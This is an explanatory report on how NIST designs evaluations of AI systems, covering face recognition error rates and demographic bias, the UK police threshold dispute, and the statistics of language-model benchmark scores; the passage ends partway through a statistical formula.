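# How NIST develops evaluation methods for AI systems, and how sector regulators set the conditions for using them

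## What NIST measures and what regulators decide

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Its work includes developing ways to test artificial intelligence (AI) systems: software that recognises faces, reads scans, writes code or answers questions. Sector regulators decide which of those systems a hospital, a carmaker or a bank may use; NIST has no general power to do so. Each regulator has legal authority over one field. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates road vehicles. A regulator rarely approves a system for every use. It limits where the system may run, for what purpose and under whose supervision, or it requires a firm to set those limits and take responsibility for them.

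### A laboratory with almost no power to compel

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 and renamed it NIST in 1988. Counsel Stack's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, an entry in a legal database, describes it as a "nonregulatory Federal agency" inside the Commerce Department. The statute, reprinted in Justia's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), sets up a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory". NIST copies its list of functions from the statute, and the first is helping industry. A company that ignores NIST's advice on AI therefore breaks no law, unless another authority has made that advice mandatory.

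One old exception is that the Secretary of Commerce can make certain NIST security standards compulsory for the federal government's own computer systems. Those standards do not bind private firms.

In some other fields, the same agency both measures and decides. NHTSA crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards that carmakers must meet. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with AI, where the testing unit inside NIST does not set standards that developers must meet.

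### How NIST builds an evaluation

NIST began its evaluation work with automated fingerprint matching in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to its *SI measurement and evaluation*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", has been the executive branch's term for AI since September 2026.) *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a NIST draft paper, defines the working vocabulary. A metric is a function that turns a system's outputs into a number or a category. A measurement applies one metric to one system using a formally described method. An evaluation comprises the task, data, metrics, methods, results and analysis.

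Developing an evaluation starts with defining the property it should measure, and much AI testing goes wrong at this step. Keller, Steed and Bergman complain in a NIST blog post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, that many evaluations never state precisely what they have measured. For example, a developer may announce that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test recorded its accuracy on a set of maths problems. Whether that accuracy is evidence of mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test captures the concept it names.

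The later steps are easiest to follow in a programme that NIST launched in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations give NIST a dataset that nobody else can get at, together with a task to perform on it. NIST keeps the data locked away, so that no developer can have trained a model on the answers. It then fixes a protocol and a metric for each task. NIST's *AITE Overview* covers three tests, in all of which the model receives text and images and replies in text:

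- In the first, the model works on data from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. There are 641 trials, and NIST scores them by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the model's numbers and the true ones.
- The second asks for a basic step in checking variants in human genomes, over 10,000 trials, with the average error rate as the score.
- In the third, the model looks for public safety emergencies in imagery. There are 3,000 trials and the metric is a detection cost function.

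The last of these metrics deserves a closer look. In its usual form a detection cost function is

cost = C_miss × P_miss × P_event + C_false × P_false × (1 − P_event)

where P_miss is the share of real events that the system misses, P_false the share of harmless scenes that set it off, and P_event how common real events are. The two C terms are prices: how bad a miss is, and how bad a false alarm is. No experiment yields those prices. Someone picks them, and two systems can swap places in the ranking when the prices change. So a judgement about harm can sit inside a metric before anyone has discussed a pass mark.

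The next steps are the uncertainty estimate, the comparison and publication. NIST runs submitted models in the order it receives them, using the same data and metric for each. The programme launched with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name and score along with "measures of uncertainty", according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). Keller and colleagues note that some presentations of AI benchmark results leave out error bars. Many also lack a baseline, such as an expert physician's performance on the cases given to a diagnostic tool.

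In its *FAQs* on the programme, NIST warns readers not to expect a system with such a score to perform similarly on new data and tasks, and adds that it does not "approve, recommend, or endorse" any product. Five years earlier, NIST had explained that AI has so many applications in so many settings that it did not believe a single metric could be meaningful for all of them, and did not expect to be able to address each application and setting individually.

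### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST groups its methods under the label TEVV, for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. People use the four words loosely, often as synonyms. NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a standard that NIST means to hand on to international standards bodies, pulls them apart:

| Term | Meaning in the outline |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | The umbrella term: determining, by a documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria |
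| Testing | One method of evaluation: measuring a defined characteristic by a strict, repeatable procedure |
| Verification | Evaluation against the specification to which the developer built the system |
| Validation | Evaluation against the requirements of a particular intended use |

A hypothetical example shows why the last two differ. A recycling plant buys a camera that watches the conveyor belt and sounds an alarm when it sees a lithium battery, because batteries start fires when the shredder crushes them. The contract requires the camera to detect loose batteries, and the supplier shows that it does, so the camera passes verification. At the plant, though, most batteries arrive inside toys and electric toothbrushes. The camera misses those, so it fails validation even though it meets its specification.

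NIST writes that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the specific requirements of the organisation. This knowledge is scattered. A model's developer understands the model but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will employ it. The end user knows the setting but lacks the technical insight. NIST is further removed from the sorting line than either of them, and can design an excellent test of battery detection without knowing what is in this town's rubbish.

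The outline also describes limits on what any evaluator can establish. Many findings about AI will be probabilistic. Some characteristics of systems built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) are "likely impossible to ascertain with complete certainty", and some heavily debated aims, including certain ethical ones, may never be fully measurable with TEVV methods. A component that works well in one evaluation may do worse in deployment, where people interact with it differently. Regulators cannot expect certainty from laboratory tests, which is one reason to control the conditions of use instead of waiting for it.

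### How a voluntary method becomes binding

Most technical standards in the United States come from private organisations in which companies, academics and officials negotiate the text. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a contractor's report for NIST, uses the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Following a standard is voluntary until someone with authority requires its use.

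Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that relies on this exception must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's Circular A-119 sets out how to apply the rule.

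The most direct route is regulation, in which an agency writes a rule requiring products to meet a named edition of a standard. That edition then has the force of law. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A later edition is not binding until the agency amends the rule, so the law can lag behind the engineering by years.

A contract can also make NIST guidance binding on whoever signs it. Defense Department contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a catalogue of security requirements. A supplier that ignores it can lose the work.

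A regulator can also recognise a standard without requiring its use. The FDA keeps a list of standards that it accepts for medical devices, and a manufacturer may declare that its device conforms to one of them instead of submitting some of the evidence otherwise needed. The manufacturer can still choose to submit other evidence instead. In practice, declaring conformity saves effort, so firms have a strong reason to do it.

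In Circular A-119, OMB also leaves it to agencies to determine the level of acceptable risk and the level of protection. It points them to consensus standards for the test methods and sampling procedures that show whether a product stays within those limits.

There may not yet be much to borrow for AI. Lane quotes NIST's 2024 plan for standards work, which found that relatively few projects in the main international AI committee concerned measurement and that none dealt with monitoring how deployed systems affect society.

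### The Risk Management Framework and the testing centre

NIST's best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and it contains no tests. NIST published it in January 2023 at the direction of Congress. It groups organisations' work under four headings: govern (assign responsibility), map (establish the context and what could go wrong), measure (assess the risks) and manage (act on them). It also names the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety, security and privacy. NIST deliberately prescribed no risk tolerance, which is the point that matters most for regulation, so each organisation has to set its own based on law, policy or its own judgement. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), as updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the framework, along with a concept note for a critical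 infrastructure version.

A small centre within NIST tests the most advanced models, and it has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *SI Research, Measurement, and Standards Division* cites that order as the reason for its own change of wording. By 12 October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The new term covers the same systems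 as the old one because the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* shows. The new names have not expanded the centre's legal authority. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and AP put its allocation at $10 million a year.

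### Operating conditions

What a regulator or a careful buyer needs from all this is a claim with its limits attached. One sentence can hold it:

> The system performs at level *p* or better, with confidence *c*, on inputs from domain *D*, for use *U*, under oversight *H*.

The last three terms are the operating conditions: the inputs and surroundings, the use, and the human supervision for which the claim holds. Engineers in driving and aviation call *D* the operational design domain, and medical device law builds on *U* under the name "intended use". For the camera at the recycling plant, the claim might be that it finds at least 95% of lithium batteries, with 95% confidence, in household recycling on a lit belt moving no faster than 1.5 metres a second, when it is used to alert staff upstream of the shredder and a sorter who can stop the belt is always there.

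| Part | What measurement can supply | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, performance | The share of batteries the camera finds, and how often it raises a false alarm | How many missed batteries are tolerable |
| *c*, confidence | How strongly the test supports the figure | How much risk to take of passing a bad system |
| *D*, domain | Whether the test material resembles the belt, and where performance drops | Which loads and belt speeds to allow |
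| *U*, use | How well the camera does at that job | Whether to rely on it for the job at all |
| *H*, oversight | How often sorters react in time | Whether to pay for a sorter on every shift |

Suppose the plant sends 1,000 batteries down the belt and the camera finds 965. Allowing for chance, that supports a claim of about 95.4% or better at 95% confidence, and the camera passes. If the plant had used only 100 batteries and the camera had found 97, a slightly higher rate, the result would support a claim of only about 92%, and the camera would fail. Confidence of 95% means that the procedure passes a camera that is really below the mark at most one time in twenty. If the plant had required 99% confidence, the original 965 would have fallen just short. Statistical methods can calculate these results exactly, but they can't determine whether a one-in-twenty risk is acceptable. The results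 also assume that the test batteries and the rubbish around them resemble what really comes down the belt. If the supplier tests the camera with clean new batteries on an empty belt, the result applies only to those conditions.

Choosing the 95% figure is harder. If 40 batteries arrive each day, a camera that detects 95% of them lets two through to the shredder. The plant could measure how often a crushed battery ignites, how fast the sprinklers respond, and how many batteries sorters miss without a camera, then use those numbers to turn a detection rate into an expected number of fires a year. Someone who answers to the workers, the neighbours and the insurer then has to decide how many fires a year are acceptable. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't settle that decision.

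In real cases different bodies fill in different parts of the sentence, and they do not always make clear which part is theirs. Five questions sort them out:

1. Who measures?
2. What do they measure?
3. Who sets the pass mark?
4. Who defines the conditions of use?
5. What happens when the system or its surroundings change?

The template has no place for the fifth, because it describes one system at one moment. NIST calls evaluation results "time-bound". This is truer of AI than of most technology, because the surroundings change and some systems keep learning after release. The recycling plant might take on a second town's waste, or the supplier might update the software. The result on file, 965 out of 1,000, would then describe the system as it was before the change, but the plant would keep relying on it unless somebody had the duty to notice and the power to order a new test.

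## Face recognition: one test, many thresholds

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a set of numbers and compares two sets to get a similarity score. To decide whether both photographs show the same person, someone has to choose a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. NIST measures how often an algorithm errs at a given threshold. Airports, police forces and shops choose their own thresholds, and one that suits one of them can be useless or harmful to another.

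### How NIST runs the test

The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test, runs continuously. A developer can submit an algorithm every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that developers send compiled software, which NIST can run but not inspect. The results therefore show how well an algorithm performs, but not how it works. NIST runs every submission on the same photographs, including mugshots, visa portraits and pictures taken at border crossings. It withholds these photographs from developers, as it does the datasets in its newer AI programme.

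There are two tasks. In one-to-one comparison, the software checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport. In one-to-many search, it looks for a face in a gallery of *N* enrolled people. Each task has two error rates:

| Task | Missing the right person | Matching the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | False non-match rate: the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold | False match rate (FMR): the share of different-person pairs that score at or above it |
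| One-to-many | Miss rate: the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person at or above the threshold | False positive identification rate (FPIR): the share of searches for someone not enrolled that return anybody at or above it |

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. NIST therefore compares algorithms at the same false match rate, such as one in a million, and reports how many genuine matches each one misses.

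Searching a gallery is harder than checking a passport because every enrolled person is another chance to be wrong. If the software compares the face with each entry separately, and the comparisons are independent, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N ≈ N × FMR

with the approximation holding while the product is small. A false match rate of one in a million sounds negligible. Against a gallery of 100,000 people it produces a false alarm in about 9.5% of searches for someone who isn't there. Some algorithms search in other ways, and their false alarm rates can stay flat as the gallery grows, so NIST tests one-to-many search separately instead of relying on the formula.

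### What the best algorithms score

In early 2026 the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's leaderboard all had miss rates below 1% with false positives held at 0.3%, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*. That August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one against a gallery of 12 million people. It also came first in matching border photographs to visa portraits, where it had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The company published its ranks but not its error rates, which buyers need.

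Algorithms well below the top of the one-to-one table, which covers more than 350, are also highly accurate. In the March 2026 results, an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th at comparing pairs of border photographs. It missed 1.08% of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million, according to *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from the trade news site Biometric Update.

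### Who bears the errors

An algorithm's average accuracy can hide large differences between demographic groups. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people, and found that accuracy varied between groups for most of the algorithms. Some developers have since narrowed the gaps. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, reports that leading algorithms are very accurate but generally still distribute their errors unevenly. The gaps are much larger for false positives than for false negatives. False positives tend to be more common for Asian and African faces, women, the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

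An algorithm's false match rate can vary widely between demographic groups. In one of NIST's examples, at a single threshold, an algorithm from Innovatrics falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

In one-to-many search, differences in false positive rates between groups can depend heavily on the algorithm, and the make-up of the gallery also matters. With one algorithm, East Asian women got false positives about 200 times as often as East European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. NIST's gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, so part of the first gap comes from there being more East Asian women to confuse. NIST warns that the figures do not carry over to other galleries.

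Poor photographs mostly cause misses. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of a dark-skinned face in too little light, a fair-skinned face in too much, and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. Critics have complained that NIST's images are cleaner than those from real cameras. NIST concedes this, but replies that the gaps in false positive rates appear even with well-lit frontal portraits, because developers have not trained the algorithms on diverse enough faces or trained them to equalise the rates. Bad images may widen or narrow the gaps, depending on the algorithm, and NIST considers the question open.

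NIST suggests setting the threshold by the group with the highest false positive rate. A system usually can't change its threshold according to who is in the picture, so the stricter setting applies to everyone and the system misses more people in every group.

### The gate, the photo search and the street

At a boarding gate, nearly everyone who steps up to the camera is on the passenger list. If the system fails to match a traveller, they can show a paper document to a member of staff. But a false match could let a stowaway on board or put someone on the wrong plane, and there may be no one checking. NIST's slides therefore recommend judging algorithms for boarding gates by their performance at a high threshold.

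A detective with a picture from a crime scene has time to look at many faces. Police have traditionally run such searches without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, and people sort through them. If the suspect is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to somebody else, so the false positive rate is 100%. The safety of the method therefore depends on how well people review the list.

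A street camera scans far more faces, and almost none of them belong to anyone the police want. Suppose 50,000 people walk past, five of them wanted. The system detects 90% of wanted people and raises a false alert for 0.1% of everyone else:

true alerts = 5 × 0.90 = 4.5

false alerts = 49,995 × 0.001 ≈ 50

The system correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent passers-by, but only about one alert in twelve is right. With the same two rates at a gate with 199 genuine passengers and one impostor, about 179 passengers would board without trouble, 20 would go to the desk, and the impostor would have one chance in a thousand of getting through. The algorithm and its error rates are the same in both places, and only the share of people who belong on the list differs.

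The 0.1% in the example is the ceiling for false alerts in most deployments under *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. The senior officer responsible for a deployment decides how many false alerts are acceptable. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 street-camera alerts from London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) in 2024–25 were true, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%, far below the ceiling. At that rate, the crowd of 50,000 would produce a false alert on roughly one day in seven.

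Those figures cannot show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To find out, a force has to send known people through the crowd and count how many the cameras detect. Essex Police did this with paid actors in 2025, using a system from the company Corsight. The system detected 50.7% of them at the force's working threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. A separate evaluation of Corsight's software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, had found a detection rate of 89%. That evaluation also confirmed that the false positive rate rises with the size of the watchlist. The rate was 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000.

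A police force also cannot safely copy another force's threshold, because developers use their own scales. One may run from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000, and the scores are not probabilities. Essex Police once said that it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm.

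### Conditions at US airports, and where NIST's tests stop

Two agencies in the Department of Homeland Security set the conditions for using face recognition at US airports. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls entry and exit. For a departing flight, it builds a small gallery from the passenger list, using passport and visa photographs that the government already holds. Searching a small gallery produces fewer false matches. At a false match rate of one in a million, the formula gives an impostor about a 0.03% chance of matching someone on a list of 300 passengers, whereas a search of 12 million people would return about a dozen wrong faces. Airlines and airports often supply the cameras, and CBP runs the matching.

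Since December 2025 CBP's rules have allowed it to photograph almost all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country. US citizens can decline and have an officer inspect their passport instead. The Transportation Security Administration also lets travellers decline the photograph at its security checkpoints and show identification to an officer. When the software finds no match, a person checks the documents.

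In a 2021 test supported by CBP, NIST used stored images to examine algorithms for this kind of paperless travel. The test could not establish whether the camera at a particular gate captures every face in a hurried queue, or whether travellers understand that they may refuse. NIST researchers have also helped measure how accurately forensic examiners compare faces, but skill in a study is different from what a tired officer does with a match on a screen. Nor do NIST's tests determine who belongs on a watchlist or what may happen to a person after an alert. The College of Policing says that forces must work out for themselves how NIST's results relate to the system they have deployed, and that testing it on realistic data will usually help.

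In the United States, a regulator might not step in until harm has occurred. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial surveillance. The agency reported that the chain's system had generated thousands of false matches.

### The British threshold dispute

Britain has the best-documented argument over who should set a threshold. It began when the National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace algorithm for the Metropolitan Police (the Met), covering live cameras, searches of stored photographs, and checks that officers make with a phone. With a watchlist of 178,000 images, the system made no false identifications at thresholds of 0.64 or higher, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. It made eight at 0.60 to 0.62, with no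 statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.56 it falsely identified 33 people, 22 of them Black. The Met had used a minimum threshold of 0.60 and moved to 0.64 in July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, warned MPs that the laboratory had tested one version of one system and that the result did not generalise.

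The dispute concerns an older Cognitec algorithm that every British force can use to search the Police National Database. The database holds about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, and forces run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using a database of about 180,000 police images and photographs of 401 volunteers recruited from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

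With no threshold, the right person came top in all but three searches. With a threshold, the results looked like this:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

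Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminates the false positives in this test but loses about seven real matches in every hundred. The difference between groups then appears in the misses instead. At 0.90, the system found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. When the laboratory assessed fairness, it concentrated on innocent people in the database, because a false positive can make them suspects, while a miss does no harm to the person the search fails to find.

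Real searches are harder than these test searches. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much security footage, and the national database is about a hundred times larger than the test database. The laboratory also left out any steps officers take to rule out wrong candidates.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a joint investigation by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month after forces objected. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, reporting on a later official inspection, gives a shorter timetable, in which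 the council told chief constables of the increase in November 2024 and lowered the setting again that month.

The police objected to the higher threshold because it cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council acknowledged in its documents that the change greatly reduced bias, but recorded complaints that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit". The police and the government also argue that the software makes no decisions. The Home Office (the interior ministry) describes a match in its *Summary* (2025) as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must each look at the match, and they must find corroboration before acting. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database.

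Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and that wrong matches also waste police time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the Home Office published the results in December 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. It called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use, but the Home Office said that the working setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or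 lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

The fall from 56% to 14% is weaker evidence for either side than it looks, because the figures count searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong. Poor images lower the scores of true matches too, so the stricter setting probably missed more real leads than the seven in a hundred estimated from the laboratory's clean photographs. The police would have needed to track which candidates turned out to be the right person to know how many leads were missed. Inspectors later found that forces often lacked the information to judge how much the searches contributed to investigations.

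### What followed in 2026

The police's defence rests on human review, but an inspection published in November 2026 by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, weakened it. Roughly a third of officers either wrongly thought that a face match met the legal standard for identification evidence or were unsure, Biometric Update reports. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* attributes this partly to less experienced investigators who didn't understand that they had to. Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but 22 of them sent in incomplete figures or none and seven had no auditor, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

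The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police mistakenly arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at home in Southampton after software used by Thames Valley Police matched him to footage of a burglary about 100 miles away, in a city he said he had never visited. Big Brother Watch says the police held him for nine hours. It accepts that face recognition searches may have a place under limits like those on DNA and fingerprints, but wants the police to stop using the current algorithm at its biased settings.

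The government's main answer is a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found no errors of either kind, for any group, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's scale. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, for instance, the system found 97.4% of Asian subjects and 92.5% of Black subjects. Even within the range, zero misses in 3,513 searches would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 0.09% if every search were independent. The searches came from only 401 people, so the true rate could be higher. The Home Office had expected the algorithm to enter service in 2026, but by November it was promising it for 2027.

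That month the government also announced a law on police face recognition, with an independent body that could pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Forces would have to produce independent test evidence that their systems do not discriminate by age, sex or race. A test of that kind already existed in 2024, but the police lowered the threshold anyway. The Home Office has said that its recommended settings for the new algorithm will draw on the laboratory's evidence. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves any later change to the national settings to the police, "as a matter of operational policy".

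## Language models: what a benchmark score means

A large language model has no fixed task, unlike a face recognition algorithm, which has one task and a right answer for every pair of photographs. People use the same language model to summarise contracts, answer medical questions and write software, so a tester first has to choose what to test it on. Testers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. In an automated benchmark, software scores the responses, so testers can run thousands of questions at little expense.

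A benchmark score is usually a single percentage, such as 80% on a set of science questions. In 2026 NIST published two documents on how to produce these scores and how far to trust them. It also opened AITE, its programme of tests on unpublished data, to produce more scores. NIST has not set a pass mark in any of this work.

### The draft guide to benchmark testing

NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, released a draft guide, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It announced the guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until 31 March. The advice is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test AI. No final version appears to have come out by early December, and international guidance published in July still cited the initial public draft. In November the centre, by then called CAISSI, moved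 on to tests of uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do compared with, say, an internet search. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about uplift until 22 February 2027.

The first part of AI 800-2 covers objectives and the choice of benchmark. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that thing directly or only stands in for it. Suppose a tax office wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions. Accountancy exam questions would be a stand-in, and they would overstate the chatbot's ability, because an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it and a taxpayer's email often doesn't. A sample of real emails, with answers written by tax officers,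 would come much closer to measuring how well the chatbot does the job.

Evaluators also have to worry about contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test questions. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) describes one precaution, a "canary string", which is a unique sequence of characters placed in the test files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on those files.

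The second part covers running the test. The evaluator fixes a protocol, which includes the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, how long it may reason and how many attempts it gets. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's four design principles as comparability, external validity (resemblance to real use), cost control and performance optimisation. These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the comparison look fair, but the prompt may work better for one model than another. A larger reasoning budget can raise both the score and the cost. DCOD gives an example from the draft in which an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Smith reports that the internet access setting matters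 especially because a model can look up the answers.

In the third part, on analysis and reporting, NIST recommends reporting scores with confidence intervals or standard errors. It also wants evaluators to share the details of their tests and to make "qualified claims" limited to what they tested. It describes publishing transcripts of what the model did as an emerging practice.

NIST concedes in its announcement that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". According to Smith's account of the draft, they work best when tasks are structured, answers are verifiable and neither changes much over time. They are less effective when quality is subjective, when the situation keeps changing, or when a person works with the model. The last limit matters most to regulators, who often allow an AI system only if a person supervises it. The number of mistakes that person misses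 depends on the person as well as the model, so measuring it requires field tests with people.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

A benchmark score of 80% can describe how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, or estimate how well it would do on all the questions that might have been in it. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

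Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that it answers question *i* correctly on any one attempt. Then, for a benchmark of *n* questions,

benchmark accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

generalized accuracy = the average of p over the whole population of similar questions

GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has 198 questions. Suppose a model answers each of them once and gets 158 right, or 80%. If the 198 are a random sample from a larger population, the usual 95% margin of error is

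1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points either way. Generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

Benchmark accuracy describes a model's performance only on the questions in the benchmark, so the choice of questions adds no error. The only source of error is variation from run to run. If the model always gets the same 158 questions right and the same 40 wrong, a single run gives its exact benchmark accuracy.

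Most models fall somewhere in between. Imagine one that always gets 138 questions right, never gets 20 right, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its expected score is still 158. Let *W* be the average variance within a question, which is the mean of p(1 − p), and *B* the variance of p between questions. With *K* runs of each question, the squared standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: W / (nK)

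generalized accuracy: (B + W/K) / n

For this model *W* is about 0.051 and *B* about 0.111, which gives the following 95% margins:

| Runs of each question | Margin for these 198 questions | Margin for the wider population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.6 points |
| 5 | ±1.4 points | ±4.8 points |
| 100 | ±0.3 points | ±4.6 points |

Repeating the test a hundred times almost eliminates the uncertainty about these 198 questions, but barely reduces it for the rest of the population. To get the wider margin down to two points, the tester would need about 1,540 questions, each run once.

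NIST's *New Report* points out that evaluators often report an average without making clear whether they mean accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) or on similar questions in general (generalized accuracy). The simple formula gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy, but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard may therefore correctly show that one model beat another on a particular set of questions, yet be poor evidence of which would do better on a new set.

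Even the wider margin rests on the generous assumption that the GPQA-Diamond questions are a random sample of similar questions. Specialists wrote them rather than drawing them at random from all scientific questions, and the benchmark's makers kept those that specialists could answer and most other people couldn't. "Similar questions" therefore means more questions written and selected in this way. A hospital pharmacist's questions come from a different population, so no formula can make the margin apply to them.

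### The statistical model and what it found

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method for getting more out of the same data, the generalized linear mixed model. Statisticians use it widely in other fields, and a close relative has long served to score school examinations. In its simplest form it is

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = aⱼ − dᵢ, with dᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that model *j* answers question *i* correctly on one attempt. The data are the right and wrong answers, each of which is a weighted coin toss with this probability.
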